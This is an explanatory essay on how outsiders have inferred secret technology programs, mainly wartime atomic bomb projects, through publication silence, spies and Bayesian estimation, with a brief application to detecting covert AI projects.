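# Historical precedents for inferring secret technology programs from outside

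## What outsiders try to learn about a secret program

Outsiders studying a secret technology program try to judge whether a rival is building something new and how far the work has got. Intelligence agencies have made such judgments since the 1940s, mostly about nuclear weapons and missiles. They reason from the program's footprint, the traces that outsiders could observe, such as buildings, materials, power use, staff and emissions. Years later, archives, captured records, inspections or confessions sometimes reveal the ground truth, meaning what the program was really doing, and historians can compare it with the original judgment.

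Outsiders have both overestimated and underestimated secret programs. Fear of a German atomic bomb was a key motive for the American and British bomb programs, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that German physicists still had no working reactor when Allied troops overran them in 1945. American agencies had followed India's nuclear program for decades, yet the tests that India began on 11 May 1998 still surprised them. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, partly blames analysts' habit of discounting moves that look irrational to them.

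The same problem now comes up with developers of artificial intelligence. A company can use a new AI system in its own research before anyone outside has used it, so hidden AI research acceleration could occur with little public evidence. A state could go further and run a covert AI project, concealing that the project exists. Based on the success of Soviet atomic spies, Ord guessed that key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years, even from an AI group as secure as Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. Rivals would then follow close behind, leaving the leader almost no spare time for safety work. But regulators learn nothing from a leak to a rival's spies, and two years is a long time in this field.

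### Five separate questions

An outsider can ask at least five questions about a secret program: whether it exists, what it is for, how large it is, how far along it is, and how fast it is moving. Outsiders can answer some of these correctly and still get others wrong. The Allies were right that Germany had a secret nuclear project, which its war office had started in the spring of 1939, but they were wrong about how far it had progressed. In 1998, American agencies knew that India had a nuclear program and could explode a device at any time, but they failed to predict when it would.

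Outsiders who learn only that a secret program exists still know very little about it, because programs vary so much in size. In 1943 the Soviet bomb program had, by Ord's figures, about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The American one employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944.

A program's purpose can change while its buildings stay the same. All five powers that worked on the bomb during the war began reactor research before they knew that a reactor would also make bomb material; they wanted a scientific instrument and perhaps a source of power. Equipment that serves both civilian and weapons purposes is called dual-use, and its presence proves little about what a program is for. In 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for enriching uranium, a step toward a bomb, but some disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's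 *Intelligence Estimates* lists the tubes among the evidence that later proved deficient.

The size of a program is also a poor guide to its progress. The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, pursued uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs, so an observer who ranked the two by the size of their plants would have misjudged which was more productive.

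Pace is harder still to infer, because it takes at least two estimates from different dates, and the trend can change sharply between them. The American atomic bomb program spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in the three years before. An outsider who extrapolated from its pace up to 1942 would probably have concluded that it would not produce a bomb during the war.

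A method can therefore do well on one question and fail on the next, and India is the clearest case. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, a collection of declassified documents, shows that the CIA was exploring the possibility of an Indian weapon as early as 1958. According to the Archive, secret collection gave officials far more detail on Indian nuclear activities than public sources could, yet the same agencies failed to warn of the 1974 test or those of 1998. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) borrows a distinction from the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton between puzzles, which have a definite answer that someone could check, and mysteries, which depend on things like human decisions. How many reactors India had was a puzzle, while whether a new government would order a test was a mystery until it decided.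 After that, it was a puzzle whose answer only a small circle of officials and ministers knew.

### Where the evidence comes from

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* lists six kinds of source. Open-source intelligence is anything publicly available, from scientific journals to commercial databases. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted messages and other electronic transmissions. Imagery includes photographs taken from aircraft and satellites, called overhead imagery. Geospatial intelligence combines imagery with other information about places. Measurement and signature intelligence uses the physical attributes of an object or event, and it covers samples of air or debris. Human intelligence comes from people, and most of its collectors, such as military attachés, work openly. A human source in the narrower sense is a spy, defector or whistleblower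 who has inside access and passes information out. Analysts also study captured equipment, which has no separate heading in the list.

None of these sources answers all five questions well. A photograph can show the size of a plant without revealing its purpose. A defecting scientist may know exactly what the plant is for but not what happens at the next site.

Rivals also know these methods, and respond with denial and deception, hiding the true signs of a program and planting false ones. Before the 1998 tests, Indian crews worked at night and returned their heavy equipment to its old parking spot at dawn (Clark 2021). Analysts can also mislead themselves by assuming that a rival reasons and chooses as they would (mirror imaging), or by basing a judgment on the most dangerous possibility rather than the most probable one (a worst-case estimate).

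In the United States, the most formal result of this work is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on a question. One or more analysts draft it, senior officials from the agencies negotiate the text, and agencies that disagree can record a dissent, sometimes in a footnote. According to the Congressional Research Service, John McLaughlin, who once ran the process, complained that negotiation waters down the judgments. Anyone studying the record has to read the dissents, because a dissent may be right even when the estimate as a whole is wrong, as with the agencies that doubted the claimed purpose of the Iraqi tubes.

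### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a starting opinion with new evidence. The CIA tried it on past crises in 1967, and one of its analysts, Jack Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, set out the version that is easiest to use by hand:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the program exists than if it does not. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that a rival has a secret program, or odds of 1 to 9. Satellite photographs then show a large guarded site in a remote area. The analyst thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing such a site if the program exists and a 20% chance if it does not, since armies guard remote sites for many reasons. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

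The evidence makes the program more likely, but the program still probably doesn't exist. The 60% is the probability of seeing the photograph if the program exists, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the program exists.

Finding nothing is also evidence. If the satellites had found no site, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.8, or one half, and the probability would have dropped from 10% to about 5%. Concealment weakens both inferences. If the rival's camouflage cuts the chance of spotting the site from 60% to 30%, a sighting raises the probability only to about 14%, and finding nothing lowers it only to about 9%.

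A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would bring the analyst to even odds if it were independent of the first, but often it is not. Zlotnick treats successive photographs of one construction site as a single item, and does the same with several reports of one event. Before 1962, more than 200 reports from agents and refugees had alleged missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Multiplying 200 ratios together, as if the reports were independent, would have produced near certainty that the missiles were there.

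Sources also lie or make mistakes. The CIA's trial allowed for this by raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the source's reliability, so a ratio of 3 from a source rated one half shrinks to about 1.7. This is more a convenient discount than an exact result. Zlotnick saw the danger that an analyst who finds missiles in Cuba implausible will rate the refugee who reports them as unreliable for that reason, and then the report can never change his mind.

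The trial replayed the evidence on whether the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The odds started at ten to one against in January 1962. By mid-September, when the real agencies published an NIE that judged the shipment unlikely, they were three to one against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. More than eight months of evidence had shifted the odds by a factor of a little over 3, and three more weeks shifted them by another factor of 3. The people who assigned these ratios in 1967 knew how the crisis had ended, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures. They also had few separate items to work with, and when items are few, the result depends mostly on the starting odds. Two analysts can therefore agree entirely about a photograph and still disagree about the program. If the photograph has a ratio of 3, an analyst who begins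 at 1% ends at about 3%, and one who begins at 50% ends at 75%.

Some evidence barely changes the odds of a hypothesis because it is about as likely to appear whether the hypothesis is true or false. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of a great power that moves troops to a small neighbor's border after weeks of threats. An analyst who already expects strong pressure short of war would find the movement about as likely with or without a coming invasion, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1. The movement looks like proof only in hindsight. Dual-use equipment is weak evidence for the same reason.

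### How estimates are graded

In September 1962, a calculation put the probability of missiles in Cuba at 25%, and the missiles came. This case alone can't show whether the calculation was wrong, because events with a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the standard remedy, which is to score many judgments together.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) distinguish calibration from discrimination in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an agency is well calibrated, about a quarter of the programs it calls 25% likely should turn out to exist. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities in some cases and low ones in others. A forecaster who predicts a 10% chance of rain every day, in a place where it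 rains one day in ten, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 25% scores 0.56 if the program exists and 0.06 if it does not. Over many cases like the guarded site, an analyst who never looked at a photograph and always said 10% would average 0.090, while one who looked every time and applied Bayes' rule correctly would average 0.083. The difference is so small that telling the two analysts apart would take a long run of cases, which the history of secret programs does not provide.

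In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee made a simpler tally, Riehle recounts, by reviewing 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers marked 25 as proved correct, 8 as "not yet proved incorrect" and 3 as wrong. They admitted that some of the wording had been vague enough to leave a wide margin of error. The small number of wrong assessments also did not reflect the committee's worst misses, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean attack of 1950.

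Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, tried to work out a similar average for NIEs and concluded that it was impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it can be done even with verbal estimates, because a reviewer can turn each phrase into a number ("very unlikely" becomes about 21%) and four people could keep up with the workload. They seem to be right about routine estimates. Estimates of secret programs are harder to check because someone first has to find out what the rival was really doing, and Riehle observes that this can be as hard as collecting the original intelligence. Physical quantities, such as a missile's range, are the easiest to check afterwards, while intentions are among the hardest. The record is therefore probably more reliable on the size of programs than on their purpose.

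### Which cases reach the historical record

The known cases are a skewed sample because they leave out programs that never came to light, which makes the methods for detecting them look more reliable than they are. Suppose that states ran 20 secret programs, that outsiders caught 12 in time, that 4 more came to light when archives opened, and that 4 never did. A historian would count 12 successes in 16, a detection rate of 75%, when the true rate was 60%. Nobody can measure this gap for real programs, though it should be smaller for a technology whose development ends in a test explosion than for one that a state can use quietly.

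The second bias makes the agencies look worse, because failures lead to hearings and post-mortems that leave documents behind, and most successes do not. McLaughlin's example, which Riehle cites, is Libya's agreement to give up its weapons programs. The public saw it as a diplomatic victory, but it followed six months of intensive intelligence work. The two biases have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel, since the first hides programs that nobody knew about and the second hides good judgments about programs that agencies were already watching.

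A warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right. In late 1995 American agencies detected preparations for a nuclear test at India's Pokharan test site, and Washington protested. Best reports that many observers credit the protest with persuading India to call off the test. Someone who simply compared predictions with explosions would count that warning as a false alarm. The protest may also have shown Indian officials some of what American intelligence could detect, and in 1998 they took great care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily pick up.

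## Inferring a secret program from missing publications

One of the easiest ways to look for a secret program is to read what a rival's scientists publish and notice when they stop. In the best-known case, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov found in 1942 that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He was right, but the papers had stopped appearing before the United States had much of a bomb program.

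### The American publication ban of 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, was largely responsible for the ban. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard first tried to arrange one in early 1939, soon after news of fission reached New York. He and his friends asked physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but to delay printing and share the manuscripts privately. Most agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because they doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and partly because an American news release seemed to have given the secret away already. On 22 April 1939 the group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real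 possibility. It also prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries started official research.

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing research on fission, while American journals continued to print it. The US government's uranium committee did very little. In April 1940, an admiral who attended one of its rare meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

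Szilard had already started in February, when he asked the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, to hold back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that neutrons would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. At Szilard's urging, Turner asked the journal to delay the paper.

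Two weeks later, the *Physical Review* of 15 June published a closely related result. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported in a letter that they had made neptunium, the first step in the process that Turner had predicted. They hadn't withheld the letter because they hadn't seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just become chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium publications. Breit asked journal editors to send him any paper related to fission. His committee reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Authors would get credit for the original date when their papers were finally published. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government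 involvement.

The arrangement lasted. After the discovery of plutonium in December 1940, Glenn Seaborg's group in California sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the details were not published until after the war. The committee could do nothing, however, about papers already published. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, had published a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material that an explosive chain reaction needs. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton built on this paper. By 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material.

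### Flerov's letters

In June 1940, while Breit was writing to editors, Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak reported to the *Physical Review* that uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. The result was important to anyone working on fission, but no American replied in print. That alone meant little, because many good papers get no reply.

The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most Soviet nuclear research, and Flerov went into the army. According to *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, he got permission late that year to travel to Kazan, where his institute had moved, and gave a talk there on the military use of nuclear energy. The audience, including the institute's director, Abram Ioffe, was unenthusiastic. So Flerov was already campaigning for a Soviet bomb project when he looked through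 American journals in early 1942 and found no new work on fission. Because this strengthened a view he already held, his reasoning should be checked with some care.

That spring and summer he wrote to Stalin, to Stalin's secretary, and to Sergei Kaftanov, the science official on the committee that ran the Soviet war effort. He took the sudden end of foreign publications as a sign that the West had begun secret work on nuclear weapons. In a letter to Kaftanov, he warned that the first state to build a nuclear bomb would be able to dictate its terms to the world. He wrote that Soviet physicists had wasted half a year and could make up for it only by resuming the work on a larger scale than before the war.

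Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Academy's uranium commission, noticed the same silence at about the same time. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy whether nuclear energy had any practical use. Khlopin answered that a military use during the current war was very unlikely. But he added that Western publications had almost stopped over the past year, and that this alone gave reason to think others took the work seriously and were doing it in secret. He and Flerov agreed that secret work was going on, but not about what it could achieve in time. The missing publications couldn't settle that disagreement, because they didn't show how close the Americans were to a bomb.

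### When silence is strong evidence

How strongly missing publications suggest a secret program depends first on how many papers used to appear. A review that Turner published in January 1940 cited nearly a hundred papers from the first year after the discovery of fission. A year with no papers can't be due to chance in a field that busy, but if a field averages one paper a year and papers appear at random, about 37% of years (e⁻¹) would have none.

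Luck is only one innocent explanation. War service can take scientists away from their research, a field can run out of interesting problems, and a company may stop publishing to protect commercial secrets, as AI companies increasingly do. Missing publications are strong evidence of a secret program only if such explanations are unlikely. The easiest way to test them is to check whether papers have disappeared on only some topics. A ban on fission papers would affect only that subject, whereas war service would reduce publications in every branch of physics.

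Suppose that an analyst in early 1942 starts with a 20% probability that the United States has a secret bomb program, or odds of 1 to 4. The analyst judges that a year without fission papers has an 80% chance of occurring if the program exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't, mostly because of war service. The likelihood ratio is 4, and Bayes' rule gives even odds. The analyst then checks the rest of physics in the same journals, which splits the silence into two cases. The numbers are invented, but they show how much this check matters:

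| What the journals show | Chance if the program exists | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fission papers, other physics normal | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| No fission papers, other physics also thin | 30% | 15% | 2 | 33% |
| Fission papers continue | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 6% |

The 5% in the first row covers the possibility that American physicists had lost interest in fission, which was hard to believe so soon after its discovery. The second row is much weaker evidence, even though the fission journals look the same in both.

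Dates also help. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of Flerov's institute and its part in the Soviet bomb project, dates the disappearance of open uranium papers to mid-1940. The United States entered the war a year and a half later, so war service explains little of the early absence of American papers. The change was less obvious to people at the time. Khlopin thought it had happened over the past year, and the American physicist Gaylord Harnwell, quoted in Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012), wrote in 1946 that free research in nuclear physics had "ceased abruptly in 1941".

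Soviet physics in early 1942 shows how the method can go wrong. War work had stopped nearly all Soviet research on fission, so an American who searched for recent Soviet papers on the subject would probably have found very few. A reader who followed Flerov's reasoning would have inferred a secret Soviet bomb program, but there wasn't one yet. The war had disrupted Soviet physics as a whole, so this case fits the second row of the table well.

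The American silence was also misleading at first. Breit's committee began withholding papers in the summer of 1940, but President Roosevelt did not approve a serious effort to explore the bomb until October 1941. Anyone who had inferred a large weapons program from the journals of late 1940 would have been wrong, although later events would have made the inference look right. The journals were silent because American physicists thought fission might be dangerous. Governments usually come to share their scientists' worries, but the delay can be long enough to spoil an estimate of a program's progress.

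### How much the letters changed Soviet policy

A British report that judged a bomb feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, months before Flerov examined the journals, but Soviet officials did nothing with it at first. The popular version of the story, which appears in Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, gets the order wrong. In that version, Flerov alerted Stalin and Soviet intelligence then confirmed that he was right.

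On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume research on uranium. Holloway attributes the order to further intelligence, including information about German work. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also credit secret reports with changing the Kremlin's mind. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says only that it is unclear whether Flerov's letter to Stalin would have made a difference on its own. Dyakov and Gurevich report that the fate of Flerov's original letters is still unknown, although one did reach Kaftanov.

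Kaftanov is the best witness in Flerov's favor. In a memoir published in 1985, he recalled that Flerov's letter and material from military intelligence had together prompted him to approach Ioffe. Kaftanov and Ioffe signed a short letter proposing a research center for atomic weapons, and *Атомная эра* identifies that letter as the basis of Stalin's order. Kaftanov's account is not very strong evidence, because it was published four decades after the event and describes his own part in it. But Flerov plausibly made a difference, because Khlopin, the obvious expert to ask, had given discouraging advice. Kaftanov was also unusually well prepared to understand Flerov's letter, having visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered.

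Most likely, Flerov's letter helped one official take the intelligence seriously but did not launch the program on its own. The order was modest. The Academy had to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible, and the project stayed small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima in 1945.

### What the ban cost and what it gained

Scientists with a dangerous result face a dilemma, because rivals can learn from both a paper and its absence. The danger of publishing was clear by 1941. That February V. A. Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, urged the Soviet defense commissar to organize work on the military use of atomic energy. In his letter, *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* (Maslov, 1941), he based his case on recent research papers, most of them from abroad. But if scientists stopped publishing, readers like Flerov and Khlopin could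 guess why. Breit's committee reduced this risk slightly by letting harmless papers through, but evidently not by enough to fool either of them.

Even so, the American ban probably gained much more than it gave away, mainly by keeping one measurement secret. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the most practical candidate, but it would work only if carbon absorbed almost no neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Anderson and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, measured the absorption and found it extremely small. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the number secret, Fermi lost his temper. He agreed only after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

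In Germany, Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons in January 1941. His figure was more than twice Fermi's, probably because his graphite contained impurities such as boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. He concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium. German researchers turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it.

Two members of Joliot's group, who had escaped to Britain, also overestimated the absorption. Unlike Bothe, they were eventually able to check their result against Fermi's. Szilard had hoped secrecy would work this way, with results passing only among friendly laboratories. Soviet physicists also didn't realize that graphite would make a chain reaction possible without isotope separation. At a conference in Moscow in November 1940, Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, said that unless another method turned up,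 a chain reaction would require much better ways of separating the isotopes of uranium or hydrogen.

Weart suggests only that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That caution seems right, because the German project had other problems. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked in 1942 what resources a bomb would need, the physicist Werner Heisenberg named a very small sum. Still, the secrecy kept German physicists away from a cheap and workable kind of reactor. For Moscow, the missing publications were only a reason to suspect a program that Soviet spies had already described in far more detail.

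## Human sources in the Manhattan Project

Soviet intelligence had human sources inside the British and American bomb programs. These sources told Moscow how the bomb worked, how much material the Americans had made and roughly when they would test it, none of which Flerov could have learned from journals. Soviet leaders still gave their own project a low priority until August 1945, partly because they did not trust the spies' reports.

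### What each spy could see

The first important leak was a British report that reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, a Briton who spied for the Soviet Union. The report came from the MAUD Committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked to study the idea of an atomic bomb. They had concluded in July that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, and that building one would take two or three years. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that President Roosevelt also heard about the British conclusions that October.

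The best later reports came from the United States. Four of the spies there had very different views of the work:

| Spy | Post | What he could report | Publicly known since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in Britain, then at Los Alamos | How to separate uranium isotopes, how plutonium behaves, the full plutonium bomb design | 1950 |
| Ted Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | The principle of the plutonium bomb, methods of separating uranium isotopes | 1995 |
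| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Rough sketches of experiments, a sample of one component | 1950 |
| George Koval | Worker at Oak Ridge, a production site in Tennessee | The making of polonium, which helped start the chain reaction | 2007 |

The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that another spy, Oscar Seborer, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

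Greenglass could describe parts he had helped to make, but Fuchs could explain why the bomb needed them. Fuchs's most valuable report was probably about plutonium. Some plutonium atoms split without being hit by a neutron, so a bomb that fires one piece of plutonium at another will start its chain reaction too early. The designers at Los Alamos so had to use explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium inward (implosion). Soviet physicists couldn't have discovered the problem themselves, because they had no plutonium to measure.

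Nuclear Weapon Archive's *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project* (1992) includes a translated briefing that Soviet intelligence prepared for Kurchatov in mid-1945. The briefing predicted that the first American test would take place at about 10 July, with a force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT. It listed American stocks of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in April, growing by 7.5 kilograms a month, and 6.5 kilograms of plutonium. The test took place on 16 July and was about four times as powerful as predicted. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs reported the production rates of both materials in September, and in October Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, received a detailed plan of the bomb.

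The spies answered most of the questions an outsider would ask about a secret program, but they apparently didn't tell Moscow what the Americans would do with the bomb. Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use it against Japan. The bombing of Hiroshima seems to have surprised Stalin, who then moved up his own attack on Japan by two days.

### How Moscow checked the reports

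Soviet officials ignored the MAUD report at first because the German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was not urgent. Beria also suspected a trap, because the material from Cairncross and his fellow spies seemed too good.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this suspicion matters. Suppose an honest spy has a 90% chance of reporting a bomb program if it exists and a 1% chance if it doesn't, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 90. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival controls the spy, and that a controlled spy has a 90% chance of reporting a program whether or not there is one. The ratio falls to about 5. If a second spy from the same ring also reports a program, and the rival controls either both spies or neither, the combined ratio is still about 5. If the second spy has no connection to the first, it rises to about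 23.

A review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, cites archival documents showing that Beria launched the atomic espionage and first drew Stalin's attention to the Western plans in early 1942. This is compatible with Beria also being an obstacle, since an intelligence chief can keep collecting reports that he doesn't fully believe.

Kurchatov, who first saw the material in late 1942, could judge the physics. In March 1943 he wrote two memoranda by hand for Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier. Extracts that Khariton and Yuri Smirnov published, now on Libmonster, show that on 7 March he compared the reports with what he already knew. A physicist in Britain had confirmed the spontaneous fission that Flerov and Petrzhak discovered in 1940. French, American and Soviet experiments agreed on how many neutrons each fission releases. Since the claims he could check were right,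 he had more reason to believe the others. Even so, he called some important conclusions dubious or poorly supported.

He was also surprised that Western physicists preferred to separate uranium isotopes by diffusion rather than by centrifuge. The report was correct, because the Americans built a diffusion plant. An expert can usually tell whether a method would work, but it's harder to tell whether a rival has chosen it.

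The second memorandum, of 22 March, dealt with a few fragmentary remarks in the spies' reports about making bomb material in a reactor. Kurchatov went back to the *Physical Review* of 1940, including McMillan and Abelson's letter, and concluded that a reactor could produce plutonium and that a plutonium bomb would not require separating uranium isotopes. He needed both sources to reach this conclusion, because the spies' remarks were too vague on their own and the published papers had been in Soviet libraries for almost three years without leading to it.

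Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. In Holloway's account, quoted by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars and left others to investigate them. This slowed the work, but it also tested the ideas well. Physicists who did not know the American answer had to find it independently, so their agreement with it was informative.

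Intelligence officers also compared their sources. The 1945 briefing names one of the explosives in the bomb and notes in brackets that other information gave a different one. Fuchs and Hall had each described the plutonium bomb, which made deliberate deception less likely. But both men worked at Los Alamos, so their agreement was good evidence of what the laboratory was building and much weaker evidence that the bomb would work.

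A spy can report honestly and still pass on his program's mistakes. Fuchs also gave the Soviets early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, and those ideas were wrong. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that Soviet scientists worked on a related design until they gave it up in early 1954.

Expert approval led to little action. In September 1944, Kurchatov wrote to Beria of the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). The following May, the two men asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. A KGB officer whom Carnegie cites blamed the lack of urgency on Beria's doubts.

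Soviet files can mislead historians too. In October 1944, Merkulov told Beria in *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)* that Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, had informed Soviet intelligence about the start of the American work in 1942. The letter is weak evidence about Oppenheimer because Merkulov was describing his own agency's achievements to a powerful superior. In the 1990s Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, made a broader accusation that included Fermi, Szilard and Niels Bohr. Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow?* found that critics had identified enough errors and implausible claims in his story to make a troubling case against it.

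### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, based on the American plutonium design, in August 1949. Holloway's best estimate in *Stalin and the Bomb* is that, without intelligence, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two to three years later. His main reason for not estimating a longer delay is that Soviet physics was already strong, which also allowed Soviet physicists to use what the spies sent.

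A 1946 forecast gives this date some support. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, physicists settled on five years as the time another country would need to make atomic weapons, which meant about 1951. They didn't yet know how much the spies had given away, so their forecast roughly describes a program without espionage. But opinions varied widely. Arthur Compton, who had directed a major Manhattan Project laboratory, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970.

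Other historians rate the spies' importance lower or higher. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that Soviet scientists spent so much effort checking the stolen data that it may have saved them no time, although it did greatly reduce their uncertainty. Frank Close, in his biography of Fuchs, credits him more than anyone else with letting the Soviet Union catch up. In Russia the argument has been bitter, because intelligence veterans and physicists both wanted the credit. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version* (1993), rejected the claim that intelligence, and not Soviet physicists, had produced the bomb. Khariton had been the bomb's chief designer, so he had a personal stake in the question.

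How much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project depends mostly on what was holding the project up. A stolen design saves little time if the builders are still waiting for plutonium, and the Soviets waited for years. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough uranium. Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which is a large part of the time historians credit all the spies together with saving. He originally aimed for a bomb in 1947, but the project ran into problems, including a year-long shutdown of the first plutonium production reactor.

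Spying seems most likely to have saved the Soviet program between one and three years. Without Fuchs's warning, Soviet designers would have learned about plutonium's spontaneous fission only after their own reactors had made some, and they might not have started work on implosion until then. The saving could have been larger if Stalin had acted on the MAUD report in 1941.

### Why security failed

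FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* summarizes the declassified official history, which records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people. During the war, American security officers also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for secret material. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

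This system was poorly suited to catching Fuchs, who didn't talk carelessly and gave his information to a trained courier. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later told Congress that its security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and got on badly. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* notes that American military intelligence saw Germany, rather than the Soviet Union, as the main threat to the project. A stricter policy could have excluded physicists the project needed, because many of the best had left-wing sympathies.

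Groves also relied on compartmentalization, telling workers only what their jobs required. This probably kept most of the project's 125,000 people from understanding what they were making. But the scientists who designed the bomb had to understand it, and two of them were spies. Compartmentalization also gives less protection against a rival with several sources, who can combine their information. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 by reading old Soviet messages, years after he had handed over the design.

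### A simple leak model

If each of N insiders has a small probability q of disclosing a secret in any given year, the expected number of disclosures is Nq a year. If the insiders also act independently, the chance of at least one disclosure in t years is about:

1 − exp(−Nqt)

If each insider independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disclosing the project in any given year, a project with 5,000 insiders has a 39% chance of at least one disclosure in its first year and a 92% chance within five years. With 50 insiders, the chances are 0.5% and 2.5%. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the risk by telling fewer people, if a small group can do the work.

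The value of q is hard to choose because it depends on what counts as a disclosure. If the Manhattan Project had employed its peak workforce of 125,000 for three full years, which overstates its size, the 1,500 recorded leaks would come to 0.4% per person per year. If only the five spies named above are counted, the rate would be 1 in 75,000, or 300 times lower. Yet those five did far more damage than the 1,500 leaks, from which Germany apparently learned nothing useful. Heisenberg, interned in England with other German physicists, at first refused to believe the BBC's report that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima.

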